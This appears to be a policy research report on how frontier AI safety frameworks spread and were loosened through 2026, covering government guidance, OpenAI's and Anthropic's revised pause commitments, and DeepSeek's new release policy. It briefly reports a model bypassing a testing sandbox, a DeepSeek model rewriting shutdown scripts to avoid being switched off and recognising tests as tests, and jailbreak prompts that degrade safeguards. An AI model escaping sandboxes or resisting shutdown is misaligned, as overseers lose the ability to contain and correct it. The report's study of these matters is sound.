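Britain is the exception, because it helped create the template with its 2023 guide, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*. The government promised in July 2024 to legislate for the most powerful models but had not introduced a bill to do so by the end of 2025. It concentrated on testing models itself. In August 2026 Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, bypassed a testing sandbox at Britain's AI Security Institute, The Straits Times reported. A government that tests models itself depends less on what developers choose to publish, but it still needs someone to act on the results.

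India published its AI Governance Guidelines in November 2025. They list loss of control among the main risks and encourage companies to publish transparency reports on harms in an Indian context. The guidelines favor "innovation over restraint", rely largely on existing laws, and set no thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

Canadian and Australian guidance contains almost none of the specific concepts from developers' safety frameworks. Canada's voluntary code for advanced generative AI, from September 2023, asks for risk management, adversarial testing and, for publicly available systems, third-party audits before release. Cohere, the Canadian developer whose safety framework has no halting conditions, signed it. Australia's Guidance for AI Adoption, from October 2025, lists six practices for ordinary organisations, such as assigning accountability and keeping human control. The Australian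 government had considered mandatory guardrails in 2024, but its national AI plan of December 2025 did not adopt them.

| Country | Document | Date | Concepts present | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | September 2026 | Loss of control, safety testing | Voluntary, feeds into standards |
| Singapore | Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI 1.5 | June 2026 | None in the frontier sense | Voluntary |
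| Japan | Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety | September 2024 | Testing, mostly for everyday harms | Voluntary |
| United Kingdom | Emerging processes for frontier AI safety | October 2023 | Thresholds, dangerous-capability tests, halting, published policies | Voluntary |
| India | AI Governance Guidelines | November 2025 | Loss of control, company transparency reports | Voluntary |
| Canada | Voluntary code on advanced generative AI | September 2023 | None, beyond general testing and audits | Voluntary |
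| Australia | Guidance for AI Adoption | October 2025 | None | Voluntary |

### Why the names of dangers travelled further than the rules

Summit declarations seem to have done little to spread capability thresholds to the guidance in this table. Singapore, Japan, Britain, India, Canada and Australia all joined the ministerial statement at Seoul in May 2024, which stressed the importance of identifying thresholds for severe risk. Of the six, only Britain has capability thresholds in the guidance listed here, and its guide predates the Seoul summit. The statement from the next summit, in Paris, set no thresholds, and Britain and the United States declined to sign it.

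Under the G7 code, companies should pay attention to weapons, cyberattacks and models that copy themselves. Its description of self-copying models is almost identical to the one in the promises that American developers made at the White House in July 2023. Neither text includes capability thresholds or halting conditions. The Chinese industry pledge also echoes the White House text and lacks both. Governments and industry bodies seem to have taken a list of dangers from an early American text without adopting the if-then rule that METR and Anthropic published two months later.

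The code asks companies to disclose their risk management policies. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, followed up with a reporting scheme in February 2025. Twenty organisations took part in the first round, including Fujitsu, NEC, NTT, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The scheme makes practices easier to compare. But participants describe what they already do, so a company with no threshold can submit a complete report.

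Safety institutes have mostly spread testing methods. Their international network began in November 2024 with ten members, including Japan, Singapore, Canada, Britain and Australia. Australia joined a year before it announced its own institute. China was outside the network, and Concordia AI reported that Chinese institutions launched their own counterpart at the Paris summit. The network's members have run joint tests of agents and of models in different languages. This fits normative isomorphism, since testers who work together come to share methods, but it gives the institutes no power over whether a developer releases a model.

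The *International AI Safety Report* reaches more governments. Thirty countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD have representatives on its advisory panel, and two of its senior advisers, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, are at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Neither the report nor the panel endorses any particular policy, so the report can state that at least twelve companies have frameworks and describe how well various safeguards work, but it cannot recommend that governments require either. Bengio and colleagues note that the few frameworks governments and international bodies have set up for general-purpose AI focus largely on transparency and risk assessment.

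### Learning, imitation or local aims

Learning is most visible in the guidance on agents. OpenClaw, an AI agent that spread rapidly in China in early 2026, prompted warnings from the industry ministry's vulnerability database on 5 February and from the national cybersecurity emergency team in March. The Ministry of State Security then issued a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual" for OpenClaw users, and TC260 drafted a practice guide, according to Concordia AI. The Chinese agencies were responding to software already in use. Singapore had begun writing rules for agents before OpenClaw spread, so the two governments may have reached similar advice without copying each other.

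Imitation of prestigious frameworks explains less of this guidance than one might expect. A government that wanted to look like Anthropic or OpenAI would have copied the most recognisable part of their frameworks, the tiered capability thresholds, but hardly any did. Japan comes closest to imitation, but it was following a G7 code whose development its own government had led.

Local aims explain the omissions better. Australia and Singapore have many organisations that use AI and few, if any, that train frontier models, so advice on buying and deploying AI applies to more of them than a rule about pausing training would. This explanation does not fit China, which has several developers near the frontier and a standards committee that takes loss of control seriously enough to have described it in three consecutive years. For catastrophic risks, version 3.0 commits China only to actively studying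 shared norms. It leaves open whether the state or the developers would decide when a model is too dangerous to release.

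## 2025 and 2026: developers loosen their commitments in similar ways

Few governments copied the if-then rule at the centre of company frameworks, and from 2025 the companies began to loosen it. By mid-2026 OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had each weakened a threshold or a promise to pause. They compete directly, so the loosening may have spread from one to another, as the frameworks had.

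### OpenAI, April 2025

In an update for the Paris summit in February 2025, OpenAI (2025) repeated its first framework's rule that only models that scored "high" or below with safeguards in place could "continue to be developed". Less than ten weeks later, it published version 2. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires the company to "halt further development" of a model with critical abilities only until it has specified adequate safeguards. It can then continue development with those safeguards in place.

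OpenAI also added a relative-risk clause, which lets it lower its safeguards if another developer releases a model with high or critical abilities and weaker safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" the release and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. These conditions are fairly strict, but they do not apply when OpenAI's safety advisers consider "the baseline risk from other deployments", which they do whenever they decide whether safeguards are sufficient.

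The revision also narrowed the list of risks. OpenAI moved self-replication and nuclear and radiological threats to a list of research topics, and dropped persuasion. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that OpenAI no longer saw mass manipulation as a critical risk. thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found OpenAI's argument for the change "entirely unpersuasive". A separate OpenAI document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, does cover harmful manipulation, including election interference.

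Some changes were improvements. OpenAI had been checking safeguards by re-running its capability tests on the model with the safeguards in place. It called this approach flawed and decided to assess each safeguard separately. It also adopted written reports on capabilities and safeguards, which it said paralleled Anthropic's, and said Meta's framework had informed its criteria for choosing risks. But *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a review of the new text, calls OpenAI's standard for safeguards on high-risk models "super vague".

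### How two companies can both lower their safeguards

Suppose Larkfield and Tarn, the two invented companies, adopt the same relative rule. A new model may add no more than 10% to the damage that people already do with the AI models on the market. That damage starts at $100 million a year. The companies take turns releasing models, and old models stay available.

| Release | Company | Yearly damage before | Most the release may add | Yearly damage after |
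|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Larkfield | $100m | $10m | $110m |
| 2 | Tarn | $110m | $11m | $121m |
| 3 | Larkfield | $121m | $12.1m | $133.1m |
| 10 | Tarn | $235.8m | $23.6m | $259.4m |

At the tenth release, Tarn may add more than twice as much damage as Larkfield could at the first. Neither company has changed its framework or broken a promise. Each could relax its safeguards because the other's last model had raised the baseline. With a fixed limit of $10 million per release, the damage would still reach $200 million, but the amount each release could add would not grow.

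If Larkfield and Tarn both made OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than a rival, it would help stop this spiral, because they cannot each be safer than the other. But they would need a shared way to measure protection, since both could sincerely believe they were ahead if each used its own tests.

### xAI and Anthropic, August 2025 to July 2026

xAI dropped its specific thresholds in August 2025, after Grok 4 had passed some of them. Almost a year later, the Future of Life Institute found that xAI still had no procedure connecting a crossed threshold to a decision about release.

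Anthropic made the most discussed change. In version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), it described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that would keep risks acceptable. Version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

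Anthropic still promises to maintain its existing protections against theft of model weights. It had planned to require strong protection against state-backed hackers once its models reached a higher level of capability, but it now makes this a recommendation for the industry.

Williams and Freund note that a footnote in the second version of Anthropic's policy, from October 2024, already let the company lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones. They argue that version 3.0 reverses the starting point. Anthropic used to begin with strong safeguards and could weaken them if rivals were careless, but it now begins with weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

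An appendix sets out those conditions. Anthropic will delay its own model if it has strong evidence that every competitor with a comparable, highly capable model can show that catastrophic risk is contained, and the delay will last until Anthropic matches them. If two developers made this promise, they would both be keeping it whether their safeguards were all strong or all weak. If the safeguards were weak, neither developer would have to improve before the other did.

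Anthropic also changed its threshold for automated AI research. On 10 February 2026 it announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the existing threshold, the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher, but that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its framework replaced that threshold with a new one, the ability to compress two years of progress into one.

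Anthropic narrowed the new threshold again in July. Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a model has not crossed the threshold if overall progress is steady, even if progress would be far slower without AI. For example, if human researchers alone would make only half the normal progress in a year because easy ideas are running out, and AI restores the normal pace, the threshold has not been crossed even though AI has doubled the pace. Anthropic defends this by saying that it wants to detect runaway acceleration and that this has been hard to define. It still listed version 3.4 as current on 2 December.

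### The July 2026 index

The changes at Google DeepMind and Meta were less conspicuous. DeepMind extended its framework to cover manipulation, misaligned models and internal use, and Meta gave more detail on how it identifies risks. But the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally", in some cases by making them depend on competitors.

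The seven reviewers graded the nine companies using 37 indicators, four of which concern safety frameworks, and the institute averaged their grades.

| Company | Safety framework grade | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| Meta | C- | D+ |
| xAI | D | F |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- |
| DeepSeek | F | F |
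| Mistral | F | F |

Anthropic ranked first on frameworks, as it had in SaferAI's earlier scores, even though it had dropped its promise. The reviewers chose their own weights, so the grades are informed opinions more than measurements. The institute has also campaigned for a pause in AI development, so it is likely to judge weaker pause pledges harshly. However, the changes at OpenAI and Anthropic are clear from the companies' own texts.

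The index also records that Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and that DeepMind's chief executive would support a pause. All three made this conditional on several well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stopping together on verifiable terms, and none offered to stop first.

It is harder to show that one company's retreat caused another's. OpenAI's drafters knew Anthropic's October 2024 policy, which contained the footnote about rivals, and may have borrowed the idea when they adopted a similar clause six months later. But all these companies were also building models that were approaching their thresholds, and the American government had become less interested in regulation, so some would probably have loosened their promises anyway. Competition is the explanation that best fits the texts, since several refer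 to rivals directly.

### The developers' reasons

The main reason is that one company's pause does little if its rivals continue. Semafor reported that an Anthropic executive told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic adds that if careful developers stopped, they would lose their ability to do safety research, and the least careful would set the pace.

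The problem is real, but every leading developer can say the same about the others, so no one can tell from the argument which of them would have slowed down if the rest had. Williams and Freund also point out that a pause could alert governments to a serious risk, and that a company persuaded by the argument should push harder for regulation.

Anthropic's other reason is that its thresholds were badly specified. In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic said that its models passed most quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. But the tests did not show that the risk was high, and a long laboratory trial was also inconclusive. By the time such trials finished, more powerful models were available. Williams and Freund add that Anthropic had an incentive not to declare a threshold crossed, because doing so would have burdensome consequences.

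The difficulty of telling whether a model has crossed a threshold is a good reason to rewrite the thresholds, but a weaker reason to drop the commitment to pause. When Anthropic faced this uncertainty in May 2025, it applied the safeguards anyway and considered the burden reasonable. Its stronger argument is that one company might be unable to achieve the security required at higher levels. RAND describes its top security level as "currently not possible".

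Anthropic offered more disclosure in place of the pause. It now publishes a risk report every three to six months that covers its public models and the riskier internal ones and explains why it decided to proceed. The August edition, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), has long sections on misaligned models and lists policy changes since the previous report. Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of safety goals. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it completed one goal in October, almost three months early, by building an automated system to find ways around its biological filters.

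Version 3.0 requires outside review only when a report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has significantly redacted the public version. Anthropic strengthened this in April 2026 by letting its Long-Term Benefit Trust request a review and approve the reviewers. But reviewers can only criticise a decision to proceed, which the old promise was meant to prevent.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and asks why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic could not. But Williams and Freund came to view the policy more favourably, because they preferred honesty about limits to a promise that Anthropic would not keep. They still worried that other companies would copy the looser commitments without the extra disclosure.

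### OpenAI and Anthropic slow down, August to November 2026

OpenAI soon had to apply its own rule on halting. On 7 August it announced that it "cannot rule out" critical cyber abilities in its next model, Astra, and that it was pausing work and slowing the model down (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached the threshold.

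In the same announcement, OpenAI described the safeguards it considered necessary. The framework requires a halt only until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, so it may never have formally required one. The slowdown was still a real precaution. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%. OpenAI had expected to update its framework before any model became critical, but its September announcement still linked to the April 2025 version.

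Anthropic went further. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still called a complete pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models.

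Anthropic therefore delayed a model while its rivals continued, even though it had withdrawn its promise to pause. This is evidence against the idea that the new policy simply gave it permission to race. It also weakens Anthropic's own argument, since delaying alone evidently did make sense. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei describing six weeks as very substantial in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But Anthropic chose the length and conditions of the delay itself, and outsiders could not have held it to either.

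Amodei wants the law to do what Anthropic's voluntary policy no longer does. According to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026), Amodei's essay proposes "blocking the training or deployment" of models that reach certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety. This is consistent with Anthropic's claim that it objects only to pausing unilaterally.

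Twelve days before the announcement, a public statement had called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the statement's organisers cited the February decision to drop unilateral pause commitments and accused the company of racing to build self-improving AI while warning against it. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of its policy at about the same time. The delay answers the charge that Anthropic would never slow down, but it does not address the complaint that the company had withdrawn a promise.

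### Learning or erosion

A revision looks like learning if the company can identify something that went wrong and the new rule should work better, but removing a rule just as one of the company's models reaches the point where it would apply looks like a weakened commitment.

| Change | Circumstances | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic tests every six months, not three (October 2024) | It had finished one round three days late and found that the short interval led to rushed tests | Mostly learning |
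| OpenAI assesses each safeguard separately (April 2025) | Its old method was a poor guide to whether safeguards worked | Learning |
| Anthropic excludes more kinds of insider from its security standard (May 2025) | It activated the standard that month, and argued that few employees could steal the weights | Probably erosion |
| xAI deletes thresholds (August 2025) | Grok 4 had passed some of them | Erosion |
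| Anthropic drops its promise to pause (February 2026) | It explained why, before its models reached the higher levels | Erosion, openly explained |
| Anthropic's trust can request outside reviews (April 2026) | Version 3.0 had required review only in narrow cases | Strengthening |

Good change logs would make these judgements easier. Anthropic keeps a dated record and admits some lapses, so outsiders can see that it removed its research threshold two weeks after struggling to rule out that a model had reached it. But the log has the least detail on the largest change, version 3.0. That entry has two sentences and a link to a blog post, while the entry for version 2.0 lists eleven changes. Anthropic also published marked-up comparisons for several small revisions, but its May 2026 list of versions had none for 3.0.

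In its log of twelve changes for version 2, OpenAI openly says it dropped persuasion and gave safety drills less priority. But it lists the relative-risk clause under "clarify our focus on marginal risk", where a hurried reader could easily miss it.

A more useful log would give the old and new wording of each promise, the reason for the change, and how close the company's best model was to the old threshold when the change was made. Outsiders cannot check how close a model was to a deleted capability threshold unless the developer publishes its test results, whereas they can check progress against some abandoned climate targets.

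## 2026: Chinese developers begin to publish their own policies

The leading Chinese developers had made few safety promises when American developers were loosening theirs. In June 2026 the Future of Life Institute found no published safety framework from DeepSeek, Alibaba or Zhipu. DeepSeek published one on 3 December.

Chinese companies had also published few safety test results. SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine of these companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found published safety test results for 31 of them (3.6%), according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Only nine of the 31 had results by launch day. Of the other 826 models, 13 had some other safety disclosure and 813 had none.

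The companies may have tested more than they published, as DeepSeek apparently did. *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*, by Chang and Hsiao, cites a South China Morning Post report that the company had quietly completed an evaluation of frontier risks. Chang and Hsiao attribute such secrecy to Chinese authorities' caution about AI risks. The SemiAnalysis count also starts in 2021, two years before the first framework, so the 3.6% figure probably understates recent practice.

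### Moonshot removes hacking material

Moonshot introduced its Kimi K3.1 Pro model in October 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 4 November. It had removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data and from the simulated tasks the model practised on, while keeping general coding skills. ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that the model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the precautions.

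The previous model scored 33%, according to The Next Web. The precautions therefore removed only about a sixth of the improvement, and Moonshot still released a model much better at hacking than its last one. But the safeguard stays with the model after someone downloads it, like the removal of weapons data that TC260 had recommended.

Moonshot also said it aims not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This is at most a partial policy, because it covers only one danger and doesn't specify a test result that would make Moonshot withhold a model. The limit also depends on what other developers have built. If an American company had a closed model that could break into a power grid, Moonshot could release an equally capable open one without extending the frontier.

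Alibaba and Tencent have also announced that they will reduce their advanced models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026). China's government had proposed export controls on some AI hacking tools about a week before Moonshot's announcement. The proposal came too late to explain what Moonshot left out of its training data, unless the company knew about it in advance.

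### DeepSeek's policy

DeepSeek's document is a 12-page summary of an internal policy on "systemic risk". DeepSeek posted it on its website on the evening of 3 December, but 观察者网 noticed that it was gone by the next day. DeepSeek may have taken it down to correct it, or because somebody objected. Press reports and copies saved by readers preserve much of the content.

DeepSeek's policy covers four risks: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. For each risk, DeepSeek asks what the model can do, whether it is inclined to do it, and whether the available safeguards can reduce the risk to an acceptable level (程, 2026, *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*). The second question matters because DeepSeek distinguishes a model that can deceive people from one that also tends to (刘, 2026, *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*).

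DeepSeek assesses its hosted service separately from the release of weights, so a model can pass one assessment and fail the other. Because downloaded weights do not include the hosted service's filters, DeepSeek promises to test the model without those filters before releasing the weights.

Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), which DeepSeek commissioned, found that without the filters, the model rewrote shutdown scripts in 40% of relevant cases to avoid being switched off, compared with 12% with the filters. The model often seemed to recognise tests of this kind as tests, so neither figure reliably indicates how it behaves in real use.

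DeepSeek decides how strictly to treat a release by comparing the new model with the strongest open-weight model and the leading closed ones. It compares them separately for each risk, because a model with mediocre overall scores could still be the best at biology.

| Tier | The model's ability in one risk area | Conditions for releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Pass the ordinary assessment |
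| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Analyse how close the model is to DeepSeek's red lines; apply safeguards, preferably ones that survive release; consider releasing in stages; get the ethics committee's approval |
| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | Show a safety margin below the red lines and document it internally; get the committee's approval |

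Whatever the tier, DeepSeek will not release a model if it judges the remaining risk unacceptable. It could then pause the release, switch to another version or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

DeepSeek never signed the Seoul commitments, but its policy is more complete than those of some signatories. According to press accounts, it includes at least seven of the nine elements that METR looks for in a framework, more than the policies of xAI, Naver, Nvidia or Cohere did. The main missing element is a promise to halt development. The reported conditions all concern release, so DeepSeek could apparently keep training a dangerous model and using it internally.

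### How the tiers work in practice

Suppose the strongest open-weight model scores 60 on a test of biological skills and the best closed model scores 80. A new DeepSeek model that scores 65 is in L2 and needs the committee's approval. If another company then releases an open-weight model that scores 70, the DeepSeek model drops to L1 and no longer needs approval, although it is as dangerous as before.

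A reasonable argument for this is that withholding a weaker model protects nobody if people can already download a more dangerous one, and it deprives researchers and defenders of a useful tool. But the new model could still add risk in other ways, for example by being cheaper to run or easier to retrain.

It also bases the first tier on a model's capabilities, although the danger may come from weak safeguards. Concordia AI found that V4 Pro 0813 trailed the leading open and closed models in all five areas it tested, which would probably put the model in L1 in each area. Yet its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100 when attackers adapted their prompts to get around its safeguards. Concordia AI warns that lower dangerous capabilities "do not necessarily mean lower deployment risk". DeepSeek would still have to assess an L1 model, but would not need the red-line analysis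 or the committee, the two most demanding steps.

DeepSeek's comparison with closed models has the opposite effect to most Western relative-risk clauses. Its rule becomes stricter if its model matches the best closed model, whereas Meta's, for example, might become more lenient if a rival has an equally capable model. DeepSeek's approach makes sense for a company that publishes weights, because it can't block a dangerous user as a closed developer can.

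The policy could still let risk escalate gradually, because its thresholds are relative to existing models. Each new open-weight model raises the level below which the next one counts as L1, and each new closed model raises the level at which L3 begins. DeepSeek has noticed the problem, since it records a model's cumulative contribution to risk as well as its marginal contribution, but recording the total does not limit it.

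### Where the parts came from

DeepSeek's policy combines Chinese and foreign ideas, and the evidence for each source varies in strength.

| Part of the policy | Probable source or closest earlier text | Evidence | Link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red lines | Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0, by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory | DeepSeek cites it | Documented |
| Four risks | EU code of practice | Same four areas and very similar definitions | Likely |
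| Ethics committee | China's AI ethics review measures of April 2026 | Companies must have one, and the names match | Likely |
| Tiers | Relative-risk clauses at OpenAI and Meta; Moonshot's aim | Similar idea | Only possible |

DeepSeek uses the five kinds of red lines that the Shanghai framework sets for these four risks. It also describes each risk by the framework's three factors: the setting, the source of the threat and the enabling abilities. The framework it chose to follow is much more demanding than the industry pledge it had signed in 2024.

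The evidence for a link to Europe is similar wording. DeepSeek's definition of loss of control, as reported in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛* (赵, 2026), uses the verbs "direct", "modify" and "shut down" in the same order as the EU code. Both texts also define manipulation by its effect on large populations or on important decision-makers. Texts written independently would be unlikely to name the same two groups, even if both covered manipulation.

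DeepSeek also uses the European term for these dangers. It notes that people call them either systemic or frontier risks, and it adopts "systemic". According to IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* (2026), the policy concerns risks from "high-impact dual-use capabilities". The EU's AI Act similarly ties systemic risk to "high-impact capabilities".

DeepSeek may have taken all of this from the EU code indirectly, and Concordia AI is the most plausible intermediary. A week earlier, Concordia AI had published its own evaluation, titled a "systemic risk assessment", with almost the same list. The code groups chemical and biological weapons with radiological and nuclear ones, but both Concordia AI and DeepSeek leave out the last two. Concordia AI also knows the European rules well, since the EU's AI Office selected it in 2026 as one of 20 organisations for a workshop on outside evaluators.

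Another possible route is the sample framework that METR (2025) based mainly on the EU code's safety chapter. An earlier version of the sample exists in Chinese, but the reported text contains nothing distinctive of it.

DeepSeek paid Concordia AI to test its model and uses red lines that Concordia AI co-wrote. SaferAI was in a similar position when it scored the framework it had helped G42 write. Concordia AI says it agreed the fee in advance and that DeepSeek could not change the findings. The unflattering shutdown result supports this.

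The committee has a domestic source in measures that the industry ministry and nine other institutions issued on 2 April 2026. The measures require companies, universities and research institutes to set up AI ethics committees, which review projects before they go ahead. Some high-risk projects need a further review by experts. A draft had required committees only "where conditions permit", but the final version removed this exception, according to Concordia AI's newsletter *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026).

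DeepSeek's AI Science and Technology Ethics Committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. They come from management and the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026). So people who build and sell the model help decide whether it is safe to release. DeepSeek invites outside experts only when it considers them necessary. However, it separates the teams that evaluate models from those that manage releases, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

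This is localisation as Acharya described it. DeepSeek took a job that Western frameworks usually give to a chief executive or a board and gave it to a body that Chinese rules already required. Its policy also kept the consequences that the 2024 pledge left out, since a failed assessment can stop a release.

The origin of the tiers is the hardest to trace. DeepSeek may have known about OpenAI's and Meta's clauses, and Moonshot had announced its own aim, defined relative to the frontier, six weeks earlier. But any company that wants to keep publishing weights has an obvious reason to compare its models with what people can already download, so DeepSeek could easily have thought of the tiers itself.

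### Why DeepSeek wrote it

Access to foreign markets is a plausible motive for Chinese developers in general. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), an account of an AI conference in Shanghai, reports that text models earn little in China and that a growing share of the companies' revenue comes from abroad. The European Commission gained the power to fine developers four months before DeepSeek published its policy. A policy that uses European categories would help a developer deal with European regulators and customers.

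This motive fits DeepSeek less well. Graylin writes that the company is partly state-owned, has no conventional business model and owes its valuation to its status as a national champion. ChinaTechNews points out that foreign organisations may still have to test the downloaded weights themselves, because DeepSeek does not promise to publish its full safety analysis.

Domestic rules explain the committee, but they did not require DeepSeek to publish a policy or set conditions for open weights. DeepSeek had responded to official attention before. Chow notes in *DeepSeek sheds light on data collection for AI training* that Beijing was increasing its oversight of the industry when DeepSeek disclosed how it filters training data.

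DeepSeek may also have wanted to keep control over whether to release its weights. In July 2026 Reuters and the Financial Times reported that the authorities were considering restrictions on foreign access to China's best models. Laboratory leaders told Graylin that nobody was pressing them to close their weights, but Graylin doubted that this would last. DeepSeek opens its policy by defending open weights, and says the policy is meant to manage the risks while preserving the benefits. If the company could show that it already withheld the most dangerous models, the government would have less reason to restrict the rest.

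The talks between China and the United States are a weaker explanation for DeepSeek's policy. Graylin thought that cooperation against criminals and terrorists who misuse AI had better prospects than proposals about loss of control, yet the policy included loss of control. It also came out more than two months after the presidents met in September. The policy may have been useful to Chinese diplomats, but only the general timing suggests that this was its purpose.

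DeepSeek's policy may well reflect real concern about stronger models. Graylin found in July that Chinese laboratories generally treated safety as a matter of compliance and that loss of control was "largely absent" from their priorities. But DeepSeek then paid for an evaluation that could embarrass it, and wrote a rule that could stop it from publishing its best work, on which its reputation depends. It also had reason to prepare for more capable models, because Concordia AI had found that V4 Pro 0813 makes it easier to find and exploit software flaws, although it cannot carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself.

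OpenAI and Anthropic had both announced new precautions in the weeks before DeepSeek published its policy, which came three days after Anthropic delayed its next model. DeepSeek is very unlikely to have set up a committee and written the policy in those three days, but the news may have influenced when it published.

The need to defend open weights at home seems to be the best explanation for the policy, because it accounts for both its subject and its timing. Concern about the models and the wish to satisfy foreign regulators probably contributed. The European wording is good evidence that DeepSeek took its categories from European sources, but weaker evidence that it wanted to satisfy European regulators.

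### What outsiders can check

The published text was only a summary, so the full policy may contain stricter limits or more exceptions. The summary relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numbers, according to ChinaTechNews. DeepSeek therefore has considerable freedom to choose the tests, the models for comparison and how large a safety margin is sufficient. 刘 doubts whether a company will strictly keep promises to itself when they conflict with its commercial interests.

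Some of the listed safeguards also look weak. 程 reports that DeepSeek expects its licences and terms of use to cover the harms in its policy. But DeepSeek mostly uses the MIT licence, which lets people use a model for almost anything, and terms of use would not deter a terrorist in any case.

The policy's removal within a day also makes its promises easy to disown, because readers can find them only in saved copies. California requires large developers to publish and justify changes to their frameworks, but DeepSeek's policy was voluntary.

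If the policy stands, its first test will be DeepSeek's next general-purpose model. DeepSeek promised to publish a model card with every such release that confirms the company assessed the model under the policy, summarises the results and explains why it released the model. Anyone will be able to check whether the card exists, and SemiAnalysis could add it to its count.

Open weights also make part of the assessment unusually easy to check. Once DeepSeek has released a model, researchers can run it without filters, compare it with other open-weight models and dispute its L1 rating. They cannot check the safety margin of an L3 model before release, because DeepSeek keeps that analysis internal and researchers get the weights only when the public does.
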